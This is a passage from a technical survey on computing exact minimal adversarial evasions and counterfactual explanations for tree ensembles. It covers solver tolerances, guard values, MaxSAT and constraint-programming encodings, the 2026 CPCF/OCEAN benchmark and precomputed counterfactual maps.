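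Binary search estimates r* from the solver's yes-or-no answers by repeatedly halving the interval that contains it, so its precision after a given number of steps depends on the width of the starting interval. Ten steps, the number Chen and colleagues use for their verifier, would narrow an interval between 0 and 1 to a width of about 0.001, which is more than the normally trained webspam model's average r* of 0.00076. Using the distance of a known evasion as the initial upper end gives a much finer result in the same number of steps. Each "yes" from an exact solver comes with an evading instance, and if that instance is closer than the tested distance ε, its distance becomes the new upper end.

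Under L∞, the search can find r* exactly, as it can for stumps, because r* always equals the distance from some feature's original value to one of its thresholds. For the HIGGS model, which has up to 76,500 thresholds, 17 questions would be enough. Under L1 and L2, a distance can combine changes to several features, so there are usually far too many possible distances to list.

If a query times out, neither end of the interval changes. The search can then try a radius closer to one end, where the query may be easier to solve, or stop and report the interval.

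The result can also depend on whether a change equal to the radius is allowed. Chen and colleagues allow a change of exactly ε, while Cascioli and colleagues require the change to be smaller than their limit. In the two-tree model, r* is 4 for the input (2, 3) under L∞, so at a radius of 4 this input is vulnerable under the first definition and safe under the second.

### What users can set in the solver

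Gurobi's *Parameters* generally advises leaving settings at their defaults unless there is a compelling reason to change them. For integer programs, Gurobi's *Parameter Guidelines* describes Threads and MIPFocus as probably the two most important settings.

Gurobi's *MIPFocus* setting controls how the solver divides its effort between finding solutions and proving optimality. The default, 0, balances the two. A value of 1 favors finding solutions quickly, 2 favors proving optimality, and 3 concentrates on the lower bound when it hardly moves. A user with a good attack already has a strong incumbent, so 2 or 3 seems better for computing r*. For a fixed-radius query on a fragile model, 1 makes more sense because the answer is likely to be yes. These suggestions are based on what the setting does; neither the 2016 paper nor the 2026 comparison reports timings for different values.

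Gurobi uses all of a machine's cores for one program by default, according to Gurobi's *MIP Models*. That suits a single difficult input. For hundreds of inputs, solving several programs at once with one thread each is usually more efficient, because doubling the threads rarely halves the time of a single search. Khouna and colleagues gave each run eight threads, so their solving times understate the processor time.

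Time limits have varied widely. Kantchelian and colleagues allowed an hour per image for the hardened model, Cascioli and colleagues a minute per full search, and Khouna and colleagues 15 minutes. Cascioli and colleagues also measured what a limit does in their two-stage method, which first searches with most features frozen and falls back on the full search if that fails. They varied the limit on the first stage for Veritas, the heuristic search from 2021, on a random forest for Fashion-MNIST:

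| Limit on first stage | First-stage searches out of time | Speedup of the whole method |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 s | 24% | 2.8 |
| 0.01 s | 12% | 3.2 |
| 0.1 s | 4% | 2.3 |
| 1 s | 1% | 1.1 |

A very short time limit sends too many inputs to the full search, and a long one wastes time on a few hard cases. The best limit probably differs between models, and Cascioli and colleagues note that tuning the limit would use up the time it saves.

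Building the program takes time too. Khouna and colleagues include it in their totals, whereas earlier papers usually reported only solving time, and in their benchmark this affects which method is fastest. Anyone with many inputs for one model can build the 2016 program once, because its tree constraints don't depend on the input. Each new input changes only the objective coefficients and, if the original class is different, the misclassification constraint. Deleting distant leaves would make the program valid for only one input, so it is better to fix their variables at 0 and release them afterwards.

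### Why the model may reject an optimal solution

A minimal evasion may not strictly exist. In the two-tree model, the input (6, 9) scores +1, and flipping it with the least change means lowering x₁ below 5. Lowering x₁ to exactly 5 is not enough, because the test is x₁ < 5. The distance can therefore be arbitrarily close to 1 but must exceed it. Such a limit is called an infimum.

Kantchelian and colleagues get a definite answer with a guard value of 10⁻⁴, which they describe as about the size of the solver's numerical tolerance. In the example, x₁ becomes 4.9999 and the distance 1.0001. (Their printed cost formula subtracts the guard value where it should add it, which would give 0.9999.)

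A guard value of 10⁻⁴ is negligible on most tasks, but it equals 13% of the average r* for the normal webspam model. It can also be wider than the interval between neighboring thresholds. If 2,700 thresholds fell at random between 0 and 1, the average gap would be 3.7 × 10⁻⁴, but about a quarter of the gaps would be narrower than 10⁻⁴. In those gaps, stepping down by the guard value would move the feature past the intended interval and possibly into a different leaf.

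If the guard value is too small, rounding can erase it. XGBoost stores feature values as 32-bit floating-point numbers, which are about 6 × 10⁻⁸ apart between 0.5 and 1. If a feature has to fall below 0.7 and the solver returns 0.7 − 10⁻⁹, the stored value may equal the stored threshold, in which case the class doesn't change.

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2019) describe this kind of failure in *RobustTrees*, their public code for the 2016 program. The code reads the thresholds from a text file that XGBoost writes with up to eight digits. Because of rounding errors, two thresholds in the file can differ by less than 10⁻⁸. An encoding that treats them as distinct lets the solver choose a value between them, even though XGBoost may be unable to represent any number in that interval. As a result, XGBoost's own prediction function sometimes assigns the solver's solution to the original class.

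Their code lets the user round the thresholds and choose the guard value, but the two choices interact. For thresholds rounded to 10⁻⁶, they advise a guard value below 5 × 10⁻⁷. Rounding can move each threshold by up to 5 × 10⁻⁷, so a guard value that small may fail to cross the original threshold, while a larger one may also cross the neighboring threshold. In the worst case, no guard value is safe. One can largely avoid the problem by reading the thresholds at full precision and moving each feature to the nearest number on the far side that the library can represent.

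Libraries also differ in how they handle a value equal to the threshold. XGBoost sends it to the right, and the Python library scikit-learn sends it to the left. Khouna and colleagues therefore close the intervals at the lower end for XGBoost and at the upper end for scikit-learn's forests. The two rules are easy to mix up, and using the wrong one can make a solution invalid. In the two-tree model, (5, 7) scores +1 with XGBoost's rule. With scikit-learn's rule it scores −3, the same as the original input (2, 3), so it is not an evasion.

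Missing values are another source of mismatches. The LIBSVM file format, common for the datasets in these experiments, omits features whose value is 0. XGBoost treats an omitted feature as missing and handles it separately, while the integer program treats it as 0. Chen and colleagues recommend writing the zeros into the file. If a feature really is missing, they advise against letting an attack change it, since the distance between "missing" and a number has no clear definition.

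A solution that the model accepts may still not be a possible input. In an image with 256 gray levels, a threshold may lie halfway between levels 100 and 101. The program can move a pixel from 101 to just below 100.5, but in a real image the pixel has to move to 100, twice as far. Setting each interval's cost to the distance to the nearest allowed value in it removes this error and makes the guard value unnecessary for that feature.

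### How small violations add up

A solver checks its constraints with rounded arithmetic, so it has to accept small violations. Gurobi's *Tolerances and user-scaling* describes separate tests for integer variables and constraints. The *IntFeasTol* setting, 10⁻⁵ by default, limits how far an integer variable can be from a whole number, so a variable at 0.99999 can count as 1. The *FeasibilityTol* setting, 10⁻⁶ by default, limits how far a constraint can be violated.

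Big-M constraints magnify these violations. Gurobi's *IntegralityFocus* page gives the example y ≤ M·b, which should force y to 0 when the 0/1 variable b is 0. If b is 0.00001 and M is a million, y can be as large as 10. The 2015 encoding of evasion has the same weakness. With M = 100, a threshold variable at 0.99999 lets the feature exceed its limit by 0.001. This is ten times a guard value of 10⁻⁴, so the feature could lie above the threshold while the program treats it as below.

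The 2016 encoding has no big-M constraints between features and tests, but violations can still add up in the score. Take a model of 1,000 trees in which the competing leaves of each tree differ by 0.1:

1. The solver sets the variable of each tree's root test to 0.99999 and counts it as 1.
2. The constraints at the root then move a weight of 0.00001 from one side of the tree to the other.
3. This changes the tree's output by 0.00001 × 0.1 = 10⁻⁶.
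4. If all 1,000 trees shift in the same direction, the total changes by 0.001.

Suppose the misclassification constraint requires a score of at least 10⁻⁴ to ensure that the class changes. An input with a true score of −0.0009 could pass, because the program would calculate its score as 0.0001. The margin would have to be more than ten times as large to rule out errors of this size.

The trees are unlikely to all shift the same way, so typical errors are much smaller than the worst case. But a deep tree can leak weight at several tests along a path, which makes the worst case even larger. Minimization also makes borderline cases more likely than they would be by chance, because a false evasion that is closer than every true one has a better objective value.

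Hard voting is much less sensitive. If each tree votes +1 or −1, its leaf values differ by at most 2, and the same calculation gives a shift of 0.02 for 1,000 trees. Actual vote totals are whole numbers, so a margin of 0.5 covers the error without excluding any true evasion.

The constraint tolerance can make fixed-radius queries inaccurate. Under squared L2, a radius of 0.001 limits the sum of the costs to 10⁻⁶, which is no larger than the default tolerance. The solver could therefore accept a sum of 2 × 10⁻⁶, or a distance of about 0.0014. Multiplying both sides of the constraint by a million makes the tolerance insignificant.

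### The settings used in 2026

To compare integer programming with solvers that work only with whole numbers or logical variables, Khouna and colleagues had to bring all methods to a similar precision. For the integer program, they set both of Gurobi's tolerances to 10⁻⁹, the smallest value allowed. They also set IntegralityFocus to 1 and reduced the margin between the class scores from 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻⁷.

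The smaller margin excludes fewer true evasions, but it needs tighter tolerances to be useful. With Gurobi's default constraint tolerance, the solver could accept a score that falls short by 10⁻⁶, ten times the margin. In the example with 1,000 trees, an integrality tolerance of 10⁻⁹ reduces the worst shift in the score from 0.001 to 10⁻⁷, which equals the new margin. With the same leaf differences, the worst shift for the standard 100-tree models would be 10⁻⁸.

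IntegralityFocus makes the solver look for solutions that remain nearly valid after it rounds all integer variables to whole numbers. Gurobi recommends this over only tightening the integrality tolerance, which often adds a lot of solving time for little benefit. The setting slows the solver modestly and doesn't always succeed. Khouna and colleagues give no timings with the default settings, so it is unknown how much the extra precision slows the solver on tree ensembles.

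Setting the tolerance to zero would not remove the problem. IBM's solver, CPLEX, allows that value, but IBM warns on its *integrality tolerance* page that rounding errors may still leave small deviations from whole numbers.

For the solvers that need whole-number scores, Khouna and colleagues multiply the scores by 10⁹ and round them. Rounding changes each score by at most 5 × 10⁻¹⁰, which they consider too small to affect the comparison between classes. But these errors can also add up. With 100 trees, the difference between two class scores could be off by up to 10⁻⁷, the size of the margin. With the 500 trees of their largest models, it could be off by up to 5 × 10⁻⁷. Rounding errors usually differ in sign and mostly cancel, so a wrong result is improbable, but the bound for a single score does not rule it out. With hard voting, the scores are already whole numbers and need no rounding.

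### Checking a solution

To check an evading instance, one passes it to the deployed model and sees whether the class changes. The input should be in the model's number format, and its distance should be computed from those values rather than taken from the solver's objective. This check takes a fraction of a second and catches every kind of false evasion described above.

Chen and colleagues check their solutions with a separate prediction function that reads the same text file as the integer program. This check only confirms that a solution evades the trees in the file. The deployed model may still classify the input differently, although Chen and colleagues say the function should always work. The function also helps diagnose failures, because if it confirms an evasion that XGBoost does not, the solver is probably not at fault.

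Before building the input, one should round the threshold variables to exact 0s and 1s, because near-integers can cause trouble in later steps. A user on Gurobi's support forum fixed variables at values from one run, such as 0.00000329, and the next run had no solution. If the rounded pattern does not evade the model, one can add a constraint that forbids it and solve again. The failed run's lower bound normally remains valid for true evasions.

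Running the tree ensemble again on the solver's solution checks only that one input, so it cannot confirm that no closer evasion exists. That depends on a correct encoding and on the solver discarding branches correctly, and an error in either may not be visible in the solution. By default, Gurobi also reports a solution as optimal once the relative gap is below 0.01%, so a slightly closer evasion may exist even without an error.

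A margin that is too large can produce a false optimum that passes every check on the returned input. Suppose that in the two-tree model (5, 7) scored +0.00005 instead of +1. It would still evade the model, at an L2 distance of 5 from (2, 3). With a margin of 10⁻⁴, the program would exclude it and return (8, 3), at distance 6. Running the deployed model on (8, 3) would confirm that the class changes, and the solver would report the point as optimal, but r* would be 5. A fast attack would expose the error if it found (5, 7), but finding nothing closer than 6 would not prove the solver right. A second solver with a different encoding would be a stronger test, provided it didn't use the same margin.

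## 2025 and 2026: constraint programming and MaxSAT against integer programming

Two newer methods compute the same optimum with other kinds of solver, so such a cross-check is possible. One uses MaxSAT, in which every variable is true or false and every constraint is logical. The other uses constraint programming (CP), in which each variable takes a value from a finite list and constraints need not be linear. Both suit tree ensembles because a model's output depends only on which interval each feature falls in.

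Alesya Raevskaya and Tuomo Lehtonen presented the MaxSAT method at the European Conference on Artificial Intelligence in October 2025, according to Raevskaya's staff profile at Aalto University. In May 2026, Khouna and colleagues published CPCF, which they describe as the first constraint programming formulation of the problem, and compared it and the MaxSAT method with OCEAN, Parmentier and Vidal's integer program. All three methods are designed for counterfactual explanations, but they compute minimal evasions when the model has two classes and there are no restrictions on the changed input.

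### Distance as a penalty for broken clauses

A clause is a list of conditions joined by "or", such as "not A or B". A MaxSAT problem has hard clauses, which every solution must satisfy, and weighted soft clauses, which a solution may violate. The solver minimizes the total weight of the violated soft clauses.

The toy tree from the 2016 paper has three tests, x₀ < 2 (variable p₀), x₀ < 1 (p₁) and x₁ < 1 (p₂), and four leaves, l₁ to l₄, with values −2, +1, −1 and +2. The original input is (0, 3), and an evasion needs a score of at least 0.

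In the MaxSAT encoding, as Khouna and colleagues restate it, x₀ has the same two threshold variables as in the 2016 program, but they are true or false instead of 1 or 0. The hard clause "not p₁ or p₀" replaces the ordering constraint that a value below 1 is also below 2. Each leaf has one hard clause for every test on its path. For l₂ these are "not l₂ or p₀" and "not l₂ or not p₁". Further hard clauses make exactly one leaf of the tree true.

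The soft clauses measure the distance from the original input:

- p₁, with weight 1, which the solution violates if x₀ rises to 1 or more;
- p₀, with weight 1, which it also violates if x₀ rises to 2 or more;
- "not p₂", with weight 2, which it violates if x₁ falls below 1.

(The published weights also divide each distance by the feature's range.) The total penalty, (1 − p₁) + (1 − p₀) + 2p₂, is the L1 objective of the 2016 program. The two methods represent the features the same way but search differently.

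Parmentier and Vidal's method now has a public software library, also called OCEAN, that includes a MaxSAT version. Its documentation, OCEAN's *Weighted MaxSAT Backend*, describes an algorithm called RC2, which approaches the optimum from below. RC2 first calls a SAT solver to find a solution that violates no soft clause. If none exists, the solver returns a set of soft clauses that cannot all hold. RC2 then raises its lower bound by the smallest weight in that set, relaxes those clauses to match, and calls the solver again.

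In the example, only l₂ and l₄ have a high enough value. The soft clause p₁ rules out both, because l₂ requires x₀ to be at least 1 and l₄ requires it to be at least 2. The lower bound therefore rises to 1, and RC2 drops the clause. The next call finds a solution with x₀ between 1 and 2 that violates no other clause, so the minimum is 1. The LP-based search solved three linear programs to prove the same result.

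The drawback of working from below is that RC2 finds only one solution, at the end of its search. If time runs out before then, the user has no evading instance, and the OCEAN library returns no intermediate solutions.

### Votes are easier to count than scores

The misclassification constraint is the hardest part to express in clauses. With hard voting, it only has to compare vote counts. One way to encode this is with a variable for each statement of the form "at least j of the first i trees vote for the new class". For two classes and 100 trees, about 5,000 such variables are enough.

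Soft voting adds up decimal scores. Once these are scaled by 10⁹ to make them whole numbers, an encoding with a variable for every possible partial sum could need billions of variables. Practical encodings are far smaller, but still much larger than a vote counter. Raevskaya and Lehtonen's formulation covers only hard voting, and Khouna and colleagues extended it to soft voting for their comparison. Poor results with soft voting therefore apply to this extension, and a better encoding of the scores might improve them.

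Deep trees also add many clauses, because the encoding has one for every pair of leaves in a tree to prevent both from being active. A full tree of depth 5 has 496 pairs and one of depth 8 has 32,640, so 100 trees of depth 8 need about 3.3 million of these clauses. They are logically redundant, because any two leaves of a tree require opposite results at the split where their paths diverge, but they can help the solver make deductions sooner.

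*Optimal counterfactual explanations for random forests with MaxSAT*, an Aalto University master's thesis with the same title as the 2025 paper, reports that the method outperformed existing approaches in most cases and did best on mostly categorical data. This is plausible because a categorical feature needs only one variable per category, while a numerical feature may have hundreds of thresholds.

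### One whole-number variable per feature

CPCF replaces a feature's threshold variables with a single variable that holds the number of the interval. For x₀ in the toy tree, call it k₀:

| k₀ | Interval | Leaves that allow it | Cost under L1 | Cost under squared L2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | x₀ < 1 | l₁ | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 ≤ x₀ < 2 | l₂ | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | x₀ ≥ 2 | l₃, l₄ | 2 | 4 |

k₀ has only one value in any solution, so no ordering constraint is necessary. The leaves restrict that value: if l₁ = 1, then k₀ ≤ 0, and if l₄ = 1, then k₀ ≥ 2. The solver looks up the cost in the table with an "Element" constraint, which returns the entry at a given position. Changing the distance changes only the table entries.

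(The paper defines a threshold's index by its position in a list that starts with the feature's lower bound. Taken literally, this makes every index one too high, so that "x₀ < 1" would allow k₀ = 1. The index should count from 0 at the lowest threshold.)

CPCF also requires exactly one active leaf per tree. Khouna and colleagues say that the conditions on the leaves already imply this and that stating it separately only speeds up the solver. As printed, however, the conditions prevent a tree from having two active leaves but allow it to have none. Without the extra constraint, the solver could leave every leaf of the toy tree inactive and get a score of 0 at distance 0.

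A CP solver works by propagation. It removes values that cannot be part of any solution, and each removal may allow others. In the toy tree, the misclassification constraint removes l₁ and l₃. Both remaining leaves require k₀ to be at least 1, so the solver removes the value 0 and derives a lower bound of 1 on the cost before trying any values. With hundreds of trees, such immediate deductions are rarer, because other trees can usually offset a leaf that favors the correct class. The solver then has to try a value for a feature and propagate the consequences through every tree that tests that feature.

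Khouna and colleagues solve CPCF with CP-SAT, a solver from Google's OR-Tools. Besides propagating constraints, CP-SAT learns clauses from failed branches, as SAT solvers do, and can use linear relaxations to improve its bounds. Its results therefore don't show how well propagation works alone.

### How the 2026 benchmark works

Khouna and colleagues used eight datasets from Parmentier and Vidal's tests and added Breast Cancer, whose nine features are all ordinal, and Seeds, which has three classes. On each dataset, they trained boosted trees with XGBoost and random forests with soft voting. They also made hard-voting versions of the forests by keeping the trees and replacing the scores at each leaf with one vote for the leaf's most likely class.

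The standard model has 100 trees of depth at most 5. Separate tests varied the depth from 3 to 8 and the number of trees from 10 to 500. Each dataset and configuration had 250 queries, from 50 inputs drawn with each of five random seeds. Every query had a limit of 900 seconds and eight threads, and the reported times include building the program. OCEAN ran on Gurobi 12, with tolerances tightened to match the other methods' precision. The benchmark also includes MACE, a 2020 method that turns the search into a series of yes-or-no questions for a satisfiability solver.

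The main tests use L1 distance and allow every feature to change freely. For the nine datasets with two classes, the optimum is therefore r*, measured in the benchmark's feature scaling. For Seeds, each query targets one of the other two classes at random, so the optimum can be larger than r*.

### Which method was fastest

With hard voting, MaxSAT solved the largest share of queries in the shortest time. It probably used only one of the eight threads, since its SAT solver, CaDiCaL, is single-threaded.

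With soft voting and boosted trees, MaxSAT was no longer competitive, and CPCF was fastest. CPCF and OCEAN both solved more than 99% of the standard queries to proven optimality for each of the three kinds of model, so at this size they differ mainly in speed. MACE was far slower than the leading methods.

For soft-voting forests, Khouna and colleagues give median total times for CPCF and OCEAN by dataset. They also list times with a plausibility constraint, which uses a second forest to exclude unusual inputs:

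| Dataset | CPCF | OCEAN | OCEAN ÷ CPCF | CPCF, plausible | OCEAN, plausible | OCEAN ÷ CPCF, plausible |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students Performance | 1.4 s | 5.8 s | 4.1 | 9.5 s | 25.8 s | 2.7 |
| Seeds | 1.6 s | 20.2 s | 12.5 | 18.5 s | 78.5 s | 4.2 |
| Breast Cancer | 1.9 s | 7.2 s | 3.8 | 16.5 s | 38.0 s | 2.3 |
| COMPAS | 2.0 s | 12.0 s | 5.9 | 17.8 s | 48.4 s | 2.7 |
| Phishing | 2.1 s | 6.8 s | 3.3 | 9.3 s | 28.0 s | 3.0 |
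| Credit Card | 3.1 s | 15.7 s | 5.1 | 12.9 s | 39.9 s | 3.1 |
| German Credit | 3.4 s | 13.9 s | 4.1 | 12.2 s | 50.7 s | 4.1 |
| Adult | 4.6 s | 10.3 s | 2.2 | 10.9 s | 27.0 s | 2.5 |
| Online News | 6.3 s | 41.9 s | 6.7 | 21.6 s | 132.5 s | 6.1 |
| Spambase | 11.6 s | 61.9 s | 5.3 | 43.4 s | 106.7 s | 2.5 |

CPCF was faster on every dataset, with and without the plausibility constraint. Khouna and colleagues say that such constraints amplify its advantage on larger or more structured datasets, which is true of the difference in seconds. But the ratio of running times fell on eight of the ten datasets, including Online News and Spambase, and hardly changed on German Credit.

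The same results include the share of unconstrained solutions that happened to be plausible. For Breast Cancer, it was 22% with CPCF and 26% with OCEAN. Both methods return an optimal point, so the difference probably comes from ties, where several inputs are equally close and each solver picks one. All twenty of these percentages are even, which suggests they come from 50 queries per dataset, not 250.

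CPCF also finds good solutions earlier. Khouna and colleagues tracked each method's best solution over time and converted its objective value to an error, scaled from 0 for the optimum to 1 for the worst solution either method had held for that query. If the optimal value is 1 and the worst is 5, a solution with value 2 has an error of 0.25. The average error fell sooner with CPCF for all three kinds of model, most clearly for random forests. CPCF may therefore give a tighter upper bound on r* when it runs out of time on a hard input, but the error curves don't test this directly because they include only queries that both methods solved.

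### Larger models

Solving times rose with tree depth and the number of trees for all methods. For soft voting and boosted trees, CPCF's median time grew much more slowly than OCEAN's. For hard voting, MaxSAT stayed fastest over much of the range, but CPCF scaled better with the number of trees. This may be because a larger vote counter slows MaxSAT down.

An unfinished query counts as 900 seconds in these medians. This doesn't change a median if more than half of its queries finish, but it hides how long the slowest ones would take.

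Khouna and colleagues summarize their advice in a small decision diagram, fitted to results from 1,690 configurations. They recommend MaxSAT for hard-voting forests of moderate size and for datasets with many ordinal features. They recommend OCEAN for some soft-voting models with a moderate number of thresholds per feature, especially if only solver time matters. For most other cases, they recommend CPCF. The diagram identifies the fastest method in 88% of cases, but it was fitted to those same cases, so its accuracy on new datasets could be lower.

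### How much of the gap is building time

Khouna and colleagues found that CPCF and OCEAN have very similar solving times when the time for building the program is excluded. Much of CPCF's overall lead therefore comes from creating variables and constraints faster.

That matters for a single query but much less for a whole test set, because a user can build the tree constraints once and reuse them. The library supports this with a cleanup step that removes the parts specific to one query and keeps the rest, according to OCEAN's *Mathematical Model*.

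Comparing papers also shows how much OCEAN's times depend on the set-up. On the eight shared datasets, with the same number and depth of trees, OCEAN took between 0.5 and 3 seconds on average in 2021. The 2026 medians are 5 to 23 times as long, despite five years of progress in solvers. Building time, tighter tolerances and the removal of restrictions on which features can change may all have contributed.

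In *Counterfactual Maps*, Khouna, Ferry and Vidal (2026) ran OCEAN with default solver settings on forests of the same size and timed preparation separately. Preparation took about 3 seconds, and each input then took an average of 1.1 seconds for Breast Cancer and 5.1 seconds for Seeds. Subtracting 3 seconds from each total in the benchmark leaves 4.2 and 17.2 seconds, more than three times as long. The computers and inputs were different, so the cause of the gap is unclear. But for someone who builds the program once and accepts default precision, OCEAN may be about as fast as CPCF on Breast Cancer, though probably not on Seeds.

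### Why OCEAN's L2 program is quadratic

Khouna and colleagues also compared CPCF and OCEAN under L0 and L2. CPCF was faster on every dataset under all three distances, and the gap was largest under L2 on datasets with many numerical features. They explain that the integer program becomes quadratic under L2, while CPCF only needs different distance values in its tables.

But integer programming does not require a quadratic objective here. The 2016 encoding is also an integer program, and its L2 objective is linear. The difference lies in what the variables represent. For x₀ in the toy tree, with a range of 0 to 10 and an original value of 0, the contributions to the objective are:

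| Method | Variables for x₀ | L1 | Squared L2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 encoding | p₀, p₁ | 2 − p₀ − p₁ | 4 − 3p₀ − p₁ |
| MaxSAT | p₀, p₁ | penalties of 1 and 1 | penalties of 3 and 1 |
| CPCF | k₀ | table 0, 1, 2 | table 0, 1, 4 |
| OCEAN | μ₀, μ₁, μ₂ | μ₀ + μ₁ + 8μ₂ | (μ₀ + μ₁ + 8μ₂)² |

OCEAN squares the change in the feature's actual value, while the 2016 encoding and CPCF use interval costs squared in advance.

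OCEAN could do the same with its existing variables. Each μ is the fraction of a segment that lies below the feature's value, so the objective could give the first segment's μ a coefficient of 1 and the second's a coefficient of 3. The sum is then 1 at x₀ = 1 and 4 at x₀ = 2, which are the correct values. It is slightly wrong between thresholds, but the best point in an interval is always the end nearest to the original unless other constraints link the values of several features. With such constraints, the best point may lie inside the interval, so the quadratic version is preferable. The benchmark had no such constraints.

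The benchmark understates what MaxSAT can express. Khouna and colleagues left MaxSAT out of the L2 comparison partly because it does not support that distance, but this limitation comes from the implementation. On the toy tree, penalties of 3 and 1 on the two soft clauses for x₀ give exactly the squared change in that feature.

The L2 results therefore show that a table of interval costs works better than a quadratic objective, but not that CP is better than integer programming at the same task. A fairer test would give Gurobi a linear L2 objective, either in OCEAN or in the 2016 encoding.

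The L1 results need similar caution, because Khouna and colleagues describe OCEAN as the state of the art in integer programming but neither test nor cite the 2016 encoding, which links features to leaves differently. The two encodings have the same relaxed minimum on the toy tree under L1, but Gurobi could still be much faster on one of them for real ensembles. Older timings of the 2016 encoding can't show which is faster, because they come from other models and older solvers. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* reports that better algorithms and hardware have made integer programming solvers between a thousand and a million times faster since the early 2000s.

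Khouna and colleagues designed the method that did best in their own comparison. Researchers usually know their own method best and tune it most carefully, even when they try to be fair. The risk of bias is smaller than usual here because one of them, Thibaut Vidal, also co-authored OCEAN, and because they report clearly where MaxSAT and OCEAN do better. An independent comparison would still be valuable.

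For research on evasion, the benchmark's largest omission is L∞, the distance used in most of the earlier comparisons of attacks and verifiers. CPCF adds up a separate cost for each feature, so minimizing L∞ would need an extra variable for the largest change. Checking whether an evasion exists within a fixed L∞ distance would be simpler, because CPCF could delete all intervals that are too far away, and MaxSAT could fix the corresponding threshold variables, leaving an ordinary SAT problem without soft clauses. The benchmark tests neither the minimization nor the fixed-distance check. It also has no image data and no model like the HIGGS model, which was the slowest in the 2019 timings.

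### Computing the map in advance

Every method so far starts a new search for each input. *Counterfactual Maps*, from February 2026, instead does most of its computation once per model. It converts the whole ensemble into a list of boxes that don't overlap, each with one predicted class. The minimal evasion is the nearest point in the nearest box of another class.

The two-tree model from the introduction has six cells but needs only four boxes. Class 1 consists of two of them, one with x₁ ≥ 8 and the other with 5 ≤ x₁ < 8 and x₂ ≥ 7. Their L2 distances from the input (2, 3) are 6 and 5, so r* is 5 and the minimal evasion is (5, 7).

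Khouna and colleagues get the boxes for a real forest with an earlier algorithm by Vidal and Maximilian Schiffer, which turns an ensemble into one large decision tree with identical predictions. A slower version of the algorithm finds the fewest possible boxes, but they chose the faster one because extra boxes have only a moderate effect on later queries.

A forest can have millions of boxes, so checking them all for each input would be slow. The method therefore arranges the boxes of each class in a KD-tree, an index that splits them into smaller and smaller groups. Each group has a bounding box, the smallest box that encloses all its members. A query then works like branch-and-bound:

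1. It opens the group whose bounding box is closest to the input.
2. If the group has subgroups, it computes the distances to their bounding boxes. If it contains only individual boxes, it measures the distance to each and keeps the best.
3. It stops when the closest remaining group is at least as far away as the best box found.

No box can be closer than the bounding box around it, so the result is exact. Khouna and colleagues prove this for every Lp distance with p ≥ 1, including L∞. The user can also change individual feature weights without rebuilding the index.

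They tested forests of up to 100 trees on five datasets, with 1,000 queries per forest. These are the averages for 100 trees of depth 5:

| Dataset | Features after encoding | Preparing the map | 1,000 queries, map | 1,000 queries, OCEAN | Nodes in the index | Memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | 13 | 0.2 s | 1.4 s | 10 min | 280 | 0.02 MB |
| FICO | 23 | 0.9 s | 17.6 s | 21 min | 4,790 | 5 MB |
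| Seeds | 7 | 2.0 min | 8.5 s | 84 min | 1.6 million | 1.1 GB |
| Pima Diabetes | 8 | 7.8 min | 32 s | 11.9 h | 4.5 million | 3.2 GB |
| Breast Cancer | 9 | 9.3 min | 45 s | 19 min | 2.5 million | 1.8 GB |

Once the map exists, a query takes between 1 and 45 milliseconds, 25 to 1,300 times faster than OCEAN. When preparation time is included, the map's total time is lower than OCEAN's from the first query for COMPAS and FICO. Matching OCEAN's total time takes 11 queries for Pima Diabetes, 24 for Seeds and about 500 for Breast Cancer. For 1,000 Breast Cancer queries, the map's total time is about half of OCEAN's.

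This speed makes it practical to compare approximate methods with the exact optimum on many inputs. Khouna and colleagues used all 1,000 inputs to check three such methods. Feature Tweaking, which looks for changes one tree at a time, found no valid solution for 41% to 93% of the inputs. LIRE, which searches only regions that contain training data, always found one, but its average distance was between 1.1 and 3.4 times the optimum. DiCE, which tries out sampled changes, failed on 1% to 17% of the inputs, and where it succeeded, its solutions were on average up to 4.8 times as far away as the optimum.

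The size of the map is the main limitation. In the worst case, the number of boxes grows exponentially with the depth of the ensemble, and Khouna and colleagues identify converting the ensemble into boxes as the main bottleneck. As with the solvers, the number of thresholds matters more than the number of features. COMPAS and FICO have only binary and categorical features in these tests, and their maps are tiny. Pima Diabetes has only eight numerical features, but its map takes up 3.2 GB. The tests include no dataset with nearly as many numerical features as Spambase, which has 57, or the digit images, which have 784.

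A map is also valid for only one model, so someone who hardens a model by repeatedly attacking and retraining it would have to rebuild the map in every round. This could still be worthwhile when the model has few features, because each round attacks thousands of training examples. For larger models, Khouna and colleagues suggest that future work could use either a simplified map that gives approximate answers with guaranteed bounds or a map that answers most queries and passes the difficult ones to a solver.
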